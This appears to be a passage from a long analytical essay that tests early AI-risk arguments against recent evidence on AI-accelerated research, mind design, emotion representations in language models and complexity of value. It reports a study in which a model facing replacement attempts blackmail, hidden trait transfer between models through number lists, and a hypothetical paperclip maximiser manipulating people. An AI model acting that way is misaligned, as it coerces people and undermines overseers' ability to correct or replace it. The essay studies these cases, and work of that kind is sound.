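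EURISKO's actual achievements are uncertain. Yudkowsky noted that the results were controversial and that Lenat may have mildly exaggerated them. Other researchers could not easily check the results because the source code was not open. At best, EURISKO belongs near the start of the middle stage, with a person sorting its good ideas from the bad ones every morning. It did show that a program able to edit its own rules can still run out of improvements if it doesn't understand what those rules do.

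### A different kind of self-improvement

AI systems now do a lot of AI research, but in a way that would have surprised Yudkowsky in 2002. Suppose a developer asks an agent based on a language model to make training more efficient. The agent reads the training code and thinks of a change. It trains one small network with the change and one without, and compares their errors. If the change helps, the developer uses it to train the next large model, so the agent's successor benefits. The agent doesn't need to know what any of its own billions of weights do, and those weights stay the same throughout the project.

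Language models can't simply look inside themselves and report what they find, either. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Like the shoppers with the stockings, it gave a plausible account that left out the actual cause. It had evidently learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it.

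Models have some access to their own workings. Later in 2025, Lindsey strengthened the internal pattern for a particular concept and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best models named the concept about 20% of the time. But that is very far from being able to understand and rewrite their own design. Yudkowsky's expectation that machines would improve themselves through insight into their own parts is *refuted* for the systems developers have built so far.

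A machine has some advantages over a brain. Developers can copy a model exactly, change one part of the copy and measure the effect, and an AI agent can run such experiments on copies of itself. But human researchers can run the same experiments, so the advantage comes from being software and has little to do with self-knowledge. It may matter more if researchers get better at interpreting networks.

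The lack of insight doesn't make self-improvement safer. A seed AI that understood its own goals could have checked that they survived a rewrite. Neither a model that helps to train its successor nor the people supervising it can read the successor's goals from its weights. They have to judge from its behaviour and from partial evidence about its internal activity. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a trait can pass between models unseen. They gave one model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers, in which a human reader would have found nothing about owls. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, provided that both had started from the same base model.

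Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* treats self-improvement as a serious danger, because the rare misalignment in present models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. But it also allows that models might become good enough at research, and well enough aligned, to find solutions that people have missed.

### Figures from inside Anthropic

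Anthropic has published more than other companies about how much its models contribute. It says its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It also says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The news site Infobae reported that, in an October filing with financial regulators, the company put Claude's share of code contributions above 90% in September and the increase per engineer at more than 45 times.

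Lines of code are a poor measure of research. Anthropic admits that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and nobody would conclude from the later figure that its engineers got more than five times as much done in the third quarter as in the second. In July, METR (2026) tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for a researcher's total output. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding, and coding and other work are partial substitutes for each other in the way that economists often assume, output rises by

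8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times.

The exponent is the share of time that went into coding. This calculation assumes that each new line of code is as useful as an old one, which is generous, and that AI helps only with code, which is too pessimistic.

Another approach is to ask the researchers. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having employees who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay concludes that this is very unlikely.

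There is good reason to distrust such answers. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, and METR (2026) thinks programmers now gain more from them. But METR can no longer measure the gain well this way, because many programmers refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. In May, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier survey at Anthropic for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

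Tests of particular research skills are more informative. With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small network and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't mean that real training would speed up 52-fold. The comparison with the person is still fair because both had the same task.

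The company has also tested agents on whole projects. It gave a group of them an open question in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers working for about a week had closed 23% of the gap between the results of weak supervision and those of training on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They devised all the experiments, but people had chosen the question and decided how to score the answers. The winning method did not transfer cleanly to the company's full-scale models.

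Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed different models the session up to that moment and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Anthropic's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

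The company had deliberately picked moments when the researcher was wrong, so this result doesn't show that the models have better judgement than a researcher. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The test shows that models are improving at this kind of decision, but people at their best are still better at it. Anthropic concludes that "we are not there yet" with AI that can build its own successor.

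In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, an estimate of the share of the company's research and development that is led by AI. The estimate for August 2026 was 26%, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models did the rating, so there is some reason to doubt the exact number.

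### METR's estimate of the speed-up

These figures each measure part of the work. The more important question is whether AI itself is improving faster as a result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt so far to answer it, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and looked at internal data on test scores, compute and staffing. They took no payment from the company.

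METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, this index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

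Internal models affect the result because they make it harder to argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that. The result also surprised some people who follow the subject most closely, including Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year.

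METR, a careful group with unusual access to confidential evidence, guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including measurements of progress in training methods and an analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

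Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this situation, which is met when progress reaches twice its fastest earlier rate and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models from July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

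### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, because better models come from more training compute as well as better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and only methods have sped up, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra's own figure is between two and three times.

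Finding better methods also takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, output rises with the square root of each. Making methods improve three times as fast with no extra compute therefore requires 3² = 9 times as much work from researchers. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much at the start, and perhaps ten times by now, because researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner when they work faster. She compares this to living in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside.

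Anthropic's staff informally estimated the gain at about 12 times, which is close to her figure. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because her figure depends on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally, and the staff's figure is a self-report, which has misled researchers before.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that compute for experiments stayed on its old path. If AI made researchers several times more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them several times more compute, since good ideas are of little use without a way to test them. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because experiments are a separate use of chips. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which progress is proportional to

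(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If both grow by the same factor, compute accounts for 45% of the gain (measured in logarithms). Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the total acceleration. This correction seems reasonable, but outsiders don't know how much research compute Anthropic added, so his estimate also rests on an assumption.

Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. AI was doing very little research then. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the recent doubling comes on top of that earlier speedup. But the earlier case shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace without AI speeding up AI research.

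### Is the loop closed?

Critics of the more dramatic forecasts mostly accept that AI helps its developers but doubt that the help will build on itself without limit. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, points out that a team with fast agents can write and debug an experiment in hours but still has to run it. Running it takes cluster time, electricity and clean data, so faster coding lengthens the queue for the machines.

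The general principle is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program gets when only part of it is sped up. Suppose AI does 80% of a research project ten times as fast as before, while the other 20% takes as long as ever. The project takes 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28 of the old time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the project would go only five times as fast. Anthropic has already met one such limit, because its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

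The slow part can shrink, though. Anthropic now has Claude review code too, and calculated that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Amdahl's law therefore limits the overall speedup for any particular division of labour, but that limit rises as AI takes over more of the work.

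Judgement may take the longest to automate. A November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch's own research, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. They tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the key findings. METR likewise reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

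The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, takes a similar view. In some projects AI systems now propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. The Institute describes the feedback loop as a possibility and thinks progress could slow down as well as speed up. It also warns that AI could advance faster than researchers can measure what models can do and test safeguards. That could happen well before the loop closes, because safety researchers would need the same help from AI, and enough time, to keep up.

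On Yudkowsky's scale, today's systems are in the middle stage. AI writes most of the code and leads a growing minority of the research, so it has gone far beyond EURISKO. But people still choose the direction, and Anthropic has not reached Bostrom's crossover. The process is partly strong in Yudkowsky's sense, because one source of discovery improves when a better model replaces an older one as a research assistant, although the other source, the human brain, has not improved.

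### What would settle the question

Good's claim that machines would help to design better machines is *borne out*. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion is *undecided*. It depends on two quantities that Bostrom identified in *Superintelligence*: "optimisation power", the amount of skilled effort applied to improving a system, and "recalcitrance", how hard the system is to improve. He wrote that the system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the first divided by the second. An AI that works on itself adds to the effort as it improves, but the easy improvements are made first, so the difficulty rises too.

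Economists who study the question often combine the two into one number, usually written *r*. It is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, the pace of research rises in proportion to the efficiency of its software, and compute doesn't limit experiments. If *r* is exactly 1, each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last. If *r* is 2, each takes about 30% less time, and if *r* is 0.5, each takes twice as long. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, and they come from a period when people did the research.

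We can't tell from METR's result which case we are in. A new tool can double the speed of research once and then add no further speedup, as a better telescope might in astronomy. If research kept speeding up with each generation of models while staff and research compute grew no faster than before, that would be evidence of an explosion. It would also help to know whether each new model speeds up research by more than the last one did. A developer could find out by giving several teams similar projects and equal compute, randomly assigning each team the newest model or last year's, and repeating the trial with every release. Outside researchers can't do this by themselves, because developers own the newest models and most of the compute.

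## How alien artificial minds should be

If machines come to design their successors, the danger depends on what the machines want. People usually guess what another mind wants by imagining themselves in its place. In two blog posts on consecutive days in June 2008, Yudkowsky argued that all human minds share nearly the same design and that possible minds vary far more. He concluded that an AI will be unlike us and that our intuitions about it will badly mislead us.

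### Why human minds are so alike

The first claim rests on Yudkowsky's calculation about eyes. If an eye needs five genes and each is carried by 20% of the population, only one birth in 3,125 has all five. The lens gene helps a child only if the other four are present, which happens one time in 625 (0.2⁴), so it hardly spreads. If each of the other four had already reached 95% of the population, all four would be present about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), and the lens gene would spread quickly. The parts of a complicated organ therefore have to become common one after another, and by the time the organ is complete nearly everybody has it.

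In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) used this reasoning to explain how people can share one human nature even though each person has unique genes. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky (2008) applied it to the machinery of emotion and thought. One bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. He made one exception, for differences between the sexes, because neither sex can drive the other to extinction.

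Some of his readers thought the rule too strict. One pointed out that a gene can spread when its partner gene is present in only 20% of the population, as long as it does no harm by itself. A gene that gives a 5% advantage alongside its partner and nothing without it has an average advantage of 1%, which is enough for selection to act on. But the average advantage shrinks fast as the number of necessary partners grows.

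Other readers mentioned species that come in several distinct forms. Most male ruffs (a wading bird), for example, defend territories, while some share a territory without fighting and a few look like females and mate by stealth. The genes responsible lie together on a stretch of chromosome that is inherited as one block, so sexual reproduction doesn't scramble them. Complex adaptations can therefore differ within a sex, but nobody has found anything comparable in human minds.

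Yudkowsky's evidence from faces is weaker. He wrote that people in every known culture show joy, fear, anger and a few other emotions with the same expressions. In 2016 Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea mostly interpreted a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, while Westerners call the same face fearful.

Evidence still supports the claim that people share a basic mental design, but genes may not explain all of the similarity. If people learn much of what is in their minds, they are alike partly because they grow up in similar bodies and a similar world, among other people. A machine can learn from our records of that world even though it can't share our ancestry.

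### A very large space

In his second post, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky asks the reader to picture a map of every possible mind, with all of humanity as one tiny dot. Yampolskiy, in *The Universe of Minds* (2014), traces the idea to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. Bostrom also used it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he described human minds as a small, tight cluster in which even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours.

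According to Yudkowsky, two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia. People and petunias at least share ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years. He therefore considered it a trick question to ask what "AIs" will do, since the word covers every kind of mind except the one we know.

He also argued that if a trillion bits are enough to specify a mind, there are up to 2 to the trillionth power possible minds, a number about 300 billion digits long. A claim that *all* minds behave in some way then has that many chances to be false, while a claim that *some* mind does has as many chances to be true. Most of those bit strings would not describe minds, and many others would describe minds that behave identically, but the number left after removing them would still be enormous.

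The practical lesson was to avoid anthropomorphism. Yudkowsky (2006) gave the example of Agent Smith, a computer program in *The Matrix* who stays cool until stress makes him lose control and sneer with disgust. The scriptwriters gave him human emotions and then had him suppress them, but there is no reason for a program to contain those emotions at all. Yudkowsky compared this mistake to explaining lightning by an angry god, which seems simple only because people don't notice how much machinery anger requires.

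### Where training ends up

The size of the space of possible minds shows that alien minds are possible, but not how likely developers are to build one, because developers don't pick minds at random. Similarly, a page of 2,000 characters drawn from an alphabet of 30 can be filled in about 10²⁹⁵⁴ ways, nearly all of them gibberish, but the next page of a novel is unlikely to be gibberish because novelists don't choose characters at random.

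Creationists mistakenly treat evolution as pure chance when they calculate that a working protein is as unlikely as a tornado assembling a Boeing 747. The blogger segyges replies in *Counting arguments and AI* that evolution isn't random even though mutations are, because selection keeps some mutations and removes others in every generation. Training a network is also a form of selection, since it favours weights that predict the training text well.

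LessWrong's *Mind design space* points out that we can safely assume a lot about a random human, including standard emotions and senses. A language model is closer to a human than a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be, because pretraining on human writing gives it many human traits that no programmer chose.

But training selects networks only by what they do on the training examples, and very different internal arrangements may do equally well on those. Researchers have to examine the inside of a trained network to find out which arrangement training produced.

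### Empathy and mirror neurons

Yudkowsky (2009) worked out one case in detail in *Sympathetic Minds*. He began with the puzzle of how people understand one another when a brain is far too complicated for anyone to work out from scratch. He answered that each of us already has a similar brain and can make it behave like the other person's, which he called *empathy*. *Sympathy* was a further step, in which one person smiles because another smiles and hurts because another hurts. He suggested that sympathy evolved because it leads people to help their relatives and keep their allies.

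A machine could run a separate model of a person, as it might model the weather, and keep the results apart from its own goals. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that wants only paperclips but needs human cooperation to get them. It would treat people as devices with buttons, and might display a smile because that made them easier to manipulate.

He relied on mirror neurons for the human side of this contrast. Vittorio Gallese, Giacomo Rizzolatti and their colleagues in Parma discovered these in 1991 while recording from an area of the macaque brain that helps control grasping. Some cells fired both when a monkey grasped an object and when it watched an experimenter do so. In the most detailed early study, these cells made up 17% of those sampled, and about half of them responded to only one type of action.

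The Parma researchers proposed that the cells let a monkey understand what it sees by activating its own plan for the same movement. Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024) describes how scientists and popular writers went much further between 2002 and 2009, using the cells to explain empathy, altruism, speech and autism. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran had predicted in 2000 that mirror neurons would do for psychology what DNA did for biology.

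The best-known critic was Gregory Hickok, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine. In *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding in Monkeys and Humans* (2009), he pointed out that nobody had tested the theory's central claim. If mirror neurons produce understanding, then disabling the area of the brain that contains them should leave a monkey unable to make sense of other animals' actions. Researchers had disabled that area and shown that the monkey grasped objects badly, but none had reported a loss of understanding.

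Hickok also offered a simpler explanation, that mirror neurons might link the sight of an action with the movement for it, while the understanding happens elsewhere. Other cells in the same area fire when a monkey merely sees something it could grasp, and most researchers think this is because the sight has become associated with a movement, not because those cells understand objects. Hickok used speech to test the idea in humans. People with damage to the areas that produce speech can often still understand it, which should be impossible if one mechanism handled both.

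Linking mirror neurons to empathy went especially far beyond the original data, since the cells first recorded in monkeys did not respond to gestures with emotional meaning. Researchers later recorded cells in surgical patients that fire when someone makes or sees a facial expression, according to the entry on mirror neurons in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. But matching brain activity doesn't show that one person feels what the other feels. Soukayna Bekkali, Peter Enticott and colleagues reviewed 52 studies of mirror activity and empathy, with more than 1,000 participants. They found a weak link in one brain region, none in another, and no evidence that the cells cause empathy, as Jarrett (2019) reports in *There is only weak evidence that mirror neurons underlie human empathy*.

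*What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (Heyes and Catmur, 2022) gives a fair idea of what remains of the claims about mirror neurons. The brain regions that contain these cells help people copy body movements and tell one kind of grip from another, but don't seem to work out anyone's intentions. Heyes and Catmur also think the cells get their properties through ordinary associative learning. A baby repeatedly sees an action while performing it, for instance when a parent imitates the baby, and the sight and the movement become linked.

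The claim that human empathy depends on mirror neurons is *undecided*, and the evidence leans against it. Yudkowsky's argument depends little on this claim, because people clearly do share feelings, whichever cells are responsible, and a machine could still predict people without sharing their feelings. The research on learning is a bigger problem for his argument, because if mirroring comes from general learning and not from a special evolved mechanism, a machine that learns might acquire something similar.

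### How much models resemble one another and the brain

Researchers can now measure whether trained networks end up alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues compared networks by which items each one represented as similar. They gave a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the captions. For each item, they listed the ten others that each model represented most similarly to it, and counted how many appeared on both lists. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its lists overlapped with the vision model's, even though the language model had learned only from words and the vision model only from images.

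Huh and colleagues think capable models converge because they all learn about the same world. But when they compared which inputs each model represents as most similar to a given input, the best pairs of models agreed on only about 16% of them. That is far more than chance would produce, but the models could still differ a lot.

An AI can resemble people in some ways without training on human data. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues examined AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They could detect many concepts that human players use, such as the king's safety, in its internal activity. The likeness must therefore have come mostly from the structure of chess.

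Researchers usually compare a language model with the brain by testing how well the model's internal activity predicts brain activity. They record activity in people's language areas while those people read sentences in a scanner, and they run the model on the same sentences. They use some of the sentences to fit a formula that converts the model's activity into brain activity, then test the formula on the rest. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did this with 43 models in 2021. On some sets of recordings, the best model predicted nearly all the variation that was predictable given the measurement noise.

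Results like this can look better than they are. Brain activity drifts slowly, so two sentences from the same passage produce similar recordings whatever they are about. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed that if researchers fit on one sentence and test on its neighbour, a formula based only on how close together the sentences came can predict the recordings better than a language model.

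Predicting responses to new sentences is a harder test. Also in 2024, Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a model to search for sentences that should increase or reduce activity in the brain's language areas, then showed them to people whose brain data had not been used to fit the formula. The predictions worked. Odd sentences produced strong responses, while "We were sitting on the couch" produced very little. So the likeness is real, at least for the part of the brain that processes language.

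The networks that companies train resemble one another and, to some degree, us, although two designs drawn from the whole space of possible minds might have almost nothing in common. The suggestion that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia has therefore held up poorly.

### Emotion concepts in a language model

The most direct evidence on Agent Smith came in April 2026. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write short stories about characters who felt that emotion. They then recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories and extracted a characteristic pattern for each emotion, which they called an emotion vector. Similar emotions had similar vectors.

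The vectors respond to meaning and not only to emotional words. In one test, a user said they had taken a common painkiller and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the stated dose from safe to life-threatening, the fear vector grew stronger and the calm vector grew weaker.

They also affect what the model does. In another test, the model played an email assistant at a company that was about to replace it, and learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. Reitz (2026), in *What Functional Emotion Actually Means*, highlights the finding that amplifying the desperation vector made the model more likely to attempt blackmail. Yudkowsky thought it made very little sense for an AI to contain human emotions that come out under stress. This model contains something that plays a similar role, though none of the results show that it feels anything.

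Anthropic's summary of the work (2026) attributes this to training. Developers push the model to act as a character with human-like traits, so it may be natural for the model to develop machinery that imitates parts of human psychology. The model also uses the same vectors for other people's emotions as for its own character's. When it writes a story, the vectors track the emotions of whoever the story is about. This is much less separation than Yudkowsky expected, since he thought a machine would keep its model of a person in a separate compartment. But sharing vectors is closer to what he called empathy than to sympathy, because it gives the model no reason to care what happens to anyone else.

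### Mistakes no person would make

Other findings better fit the view that artificial minds would be alien. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that a network correctly labelled a panda, with 58% confidence, and changed every pixel by an amount too small to see. The network then labelled it a gibbon, with 99% confidence. Other networks often mislabel images altered this way too, so networks can resemble one another in ways that people don't share.

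Language models have made equally odd mistakes. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often couldn't name Tom Cruise when asked who her son was. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that some models were more than twice as likely to get a mathematics problem wrong when it included an irrelevant remark about how much cats sleep.

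For years, models that could write a passable essay also miscounted the letters in "strawberry", because a model receives words as numbered fragments rather than letters and has to remember how each fragment is spelled. People make systematic mistakes for similar reasons, such as seeing two equal lines as different lengths in the Müller-Lyer illusion, but we don't consider people alien because of them. Newer models have also overcome many of the earlier models' failures.

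The unevenness of models' abilities has lasted longer. We can assume that a person who proves a hard theorem can also judge a philosophical argument or notice that a plan is silly. Models have proved theorems that no human could while still judging philosophical arguments less well than METR's staff do. Intuition probably misleads people most here in practice, because an employer who sees a model do one difficult job well will tend to trust it with another that seems easier.

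### What likeness shows about motives

None of this settles what such a machine wants, and there are two reasonable ways to read the evidence.

On the first reading, a model's likeness to humans helps predict its behaviour. The model's concepts of fear and desperation came from human writing, and they influence its actions roughly as those emotions would influence a person's. Asking what a desperate employee might do would have led someone to predict the blackmail, which they might have missed if they refused to think in human terms. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Identifies ‘Emotional Vectors’ Inside Claude That Can Influence AI Behavior* describes the research as a case for "a calibrated form of anthropomorphism". A model's motives may also be recognisably human if they come from the same text as its concepts.

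Learning from people's writing also has a downside, because a model can pick up the resentment and lust for status that the early writers thought a machine would lack.

On the second reading, a machine's likeness to a human mind shows only what the machine knows. Yudkowsky's paperclip maker would need an excellent grasp of human emotion to manipulate people, so finding that grasp in a machine doesn't show that its goals are any less alien. Comparisons with the brain don't show this either, because they cover the areas that process language, while human drives depend heavily on the hypothalamus and brainstem, which nobody has matched to a language model. Training on a few thousand bad examples can also turn a well-behaved model malicious while leaving most of what it knows intact, so nearly the same representations can serve very different goals.

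The second reading is right that a machine can know about a motive without having it. However, it explains the experiment with desperation less well, because the researchers changed the strength of a pattern and the model's choices changed with it. If the model only stored the concept, as Yudkowsky's paperclip maker would, changing the pattern should not have had that effect. Desperation makes people try harder to get whatever they are desperate for, so we can know that a model has something like it without knowing what the model is trying to get or avoid.

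Yudkowsky's claim that possible minds vary enormously is *borne out*. His conclusion that human intuition will generally mislead us about AI is *refuted* for the everyday behaviour of language models and *undecided* for their motives. Further training could make models stranger, because reinforcement learning rewards results even when a person would not have reached them the same way. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues read the private reasoning of OpenAI's o3, which had gone through a great deal of such training, and found that some of it was no longer ordinary English. The model repeatedly used words such as "watchers" and "disclaim" in senses that the researchers could only partly work out.

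## Human values as a complicated product of evolution

Even if a machine thinks in ways that people recognise, its developers still have to get it to want what people want. The early writers expected this to be hard, and one of their main reasons was the *complexity of value*, the claim that no short rule captures what humans care about. They used evolutionary psychology to explain this complexity.

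In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky considers an AI whose programmers must finish its goals in advance, and which then learns nothing more from people about what they want. He argues that its goals would have to contain a lot of information for it to act acceptably. He measures this information by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity.

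### From one standard to many desires

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky explained where the complexity came from. The essay doesn't mention AI, but together with his other writings of the time it leads to an argument about machines:

1. Natural selection favours genes by a single standard, the number of copies they leave.
2. It nevertheless gave people many separate desires, and none of them is a desire to leave copies of genes.
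3. No short rule captures those desires.
4. An AI that follows a short rule will sacrifice whatever the rule leaves out.

The first premise is ordinary biology. The second follows from how little an animal can foresee. A squirrel can't work out that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter and breed in spring, but a squirrel that likes fat will eat it anyway. Selection therefore favoured brains that found sugar, sex, status and the company of allies, among other things, immediately rewarding. In Yudkowsky's phrase, selection's single standard "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". When our ancestors became able to plan far ahead, they planned how to get the things they already liked, and people now use contraception and eat sweets that harm them.

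People don't try to maximise their number of descendants, so the second premise is sound. But we may have far fewer than a thousand inborn drives. If Cannell and Byrnes are roughly right about the brain, a modest number of drives and a lot of learning could produce the rest of our values, such as a love of Bach, which no gene codes for. Our values would be just as varied, but much of the information in them would come from culture. This matters for AI because people have written a lot about what they value, and a machine can read it.

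To support the third premise, Yudkowsky cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, which includes health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, fairness, freedom and adventure. He argues that people want freedom for more than the happiness it brings. A warehouse of brains held at maximum pleasure would probably produce more happiness than freedom does, but most people who value freedom don't want that.

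He also points out that most long strings of data have no short description. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 1,000 bytes, but fewer than 2⁷⁹²¹ strings of 990 bytes or less. So fewer than one 1,000-byte string in 2⁷⁹ (about 6 × 10²³) has a description even 10 bytes shorter than itself. This argument is weak because it applies to strings picked at random. English prose isn't random, and an ordinary compression program cuts it to less than half its length. Better evidence is that philosophers have looked for a short moral rule for more than two thousand years without finding one that most people accept.

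### A rule for rescuing someone

The best-known example of the fourth premise comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A man in a wheelchair is outside a burning building, and his elderly mother is inside. He has a device that can bring about any outcome he specifies, but it doesn't understand English. He shows it her photograph and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is farther from the centre of the building.

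Suppose a firefighter would carry the man's mother to the pavement, 20 metres from the centre of the building, while a gas explosion would throw her body 60 metres. The explosion scores three times as high, so the building explodes. If the man forbids explosions, his mother may fall out of a window and break her neck. If he requires that she live, she may live with terrible burns. He also cares about her state of mind, the rescuers' lives and the family dog, and would give up some of these for others, but only within limits. Each correction rules out one disaster he thought of. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

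The original rule sounds safe because a human helper would never consider blowing up the building. It might work with a weak device, if the easiest way to move her were an ordinary rescue. The rule's omissions become more dangerous as the device gets better at finding unusual ways to score well.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) tested moral theories by imagining a genie that enforces each one literally throughout the universe. If the rule is to maximise pleasure, the genie might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience. If the rule is to minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. If the rule is to satisfy people's desires, the easiest way to follow it might be to rewire people so that they want only to lie on the ground.

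In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a mathematical version of the fourth premise. In their model, people value several things that compete for limited resources, and a machine's goal includes only some of them. Under fairly general conditions, a machine that pursues this goal without limit eventually makes people worse off than if it had never started. But people do better if they can keep revising the goal as they see the results. The premise is therefore strongest when the goal is fixed and nobody can correct the machine.

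In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky went further and argued that a nearly complete set of values could be as bad as a crude one. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it for ever. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, questioned this in 2022 by pointing to image generators. A face is also complicated, and leaving out the nose would ruin it, yet these systems learn to draw convincing faces without anyone listing the parts. This is good evidence that a network can learn a complicated concept without dropping a crucial piece. However, drawing a typical face is easier than finding the most face-like image possible, because the image a network scores highest may not look like a face at all. A machine that tries to make the future as good as possible is doing something closer to the second task.

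### The evidence from psychology and neuroscience

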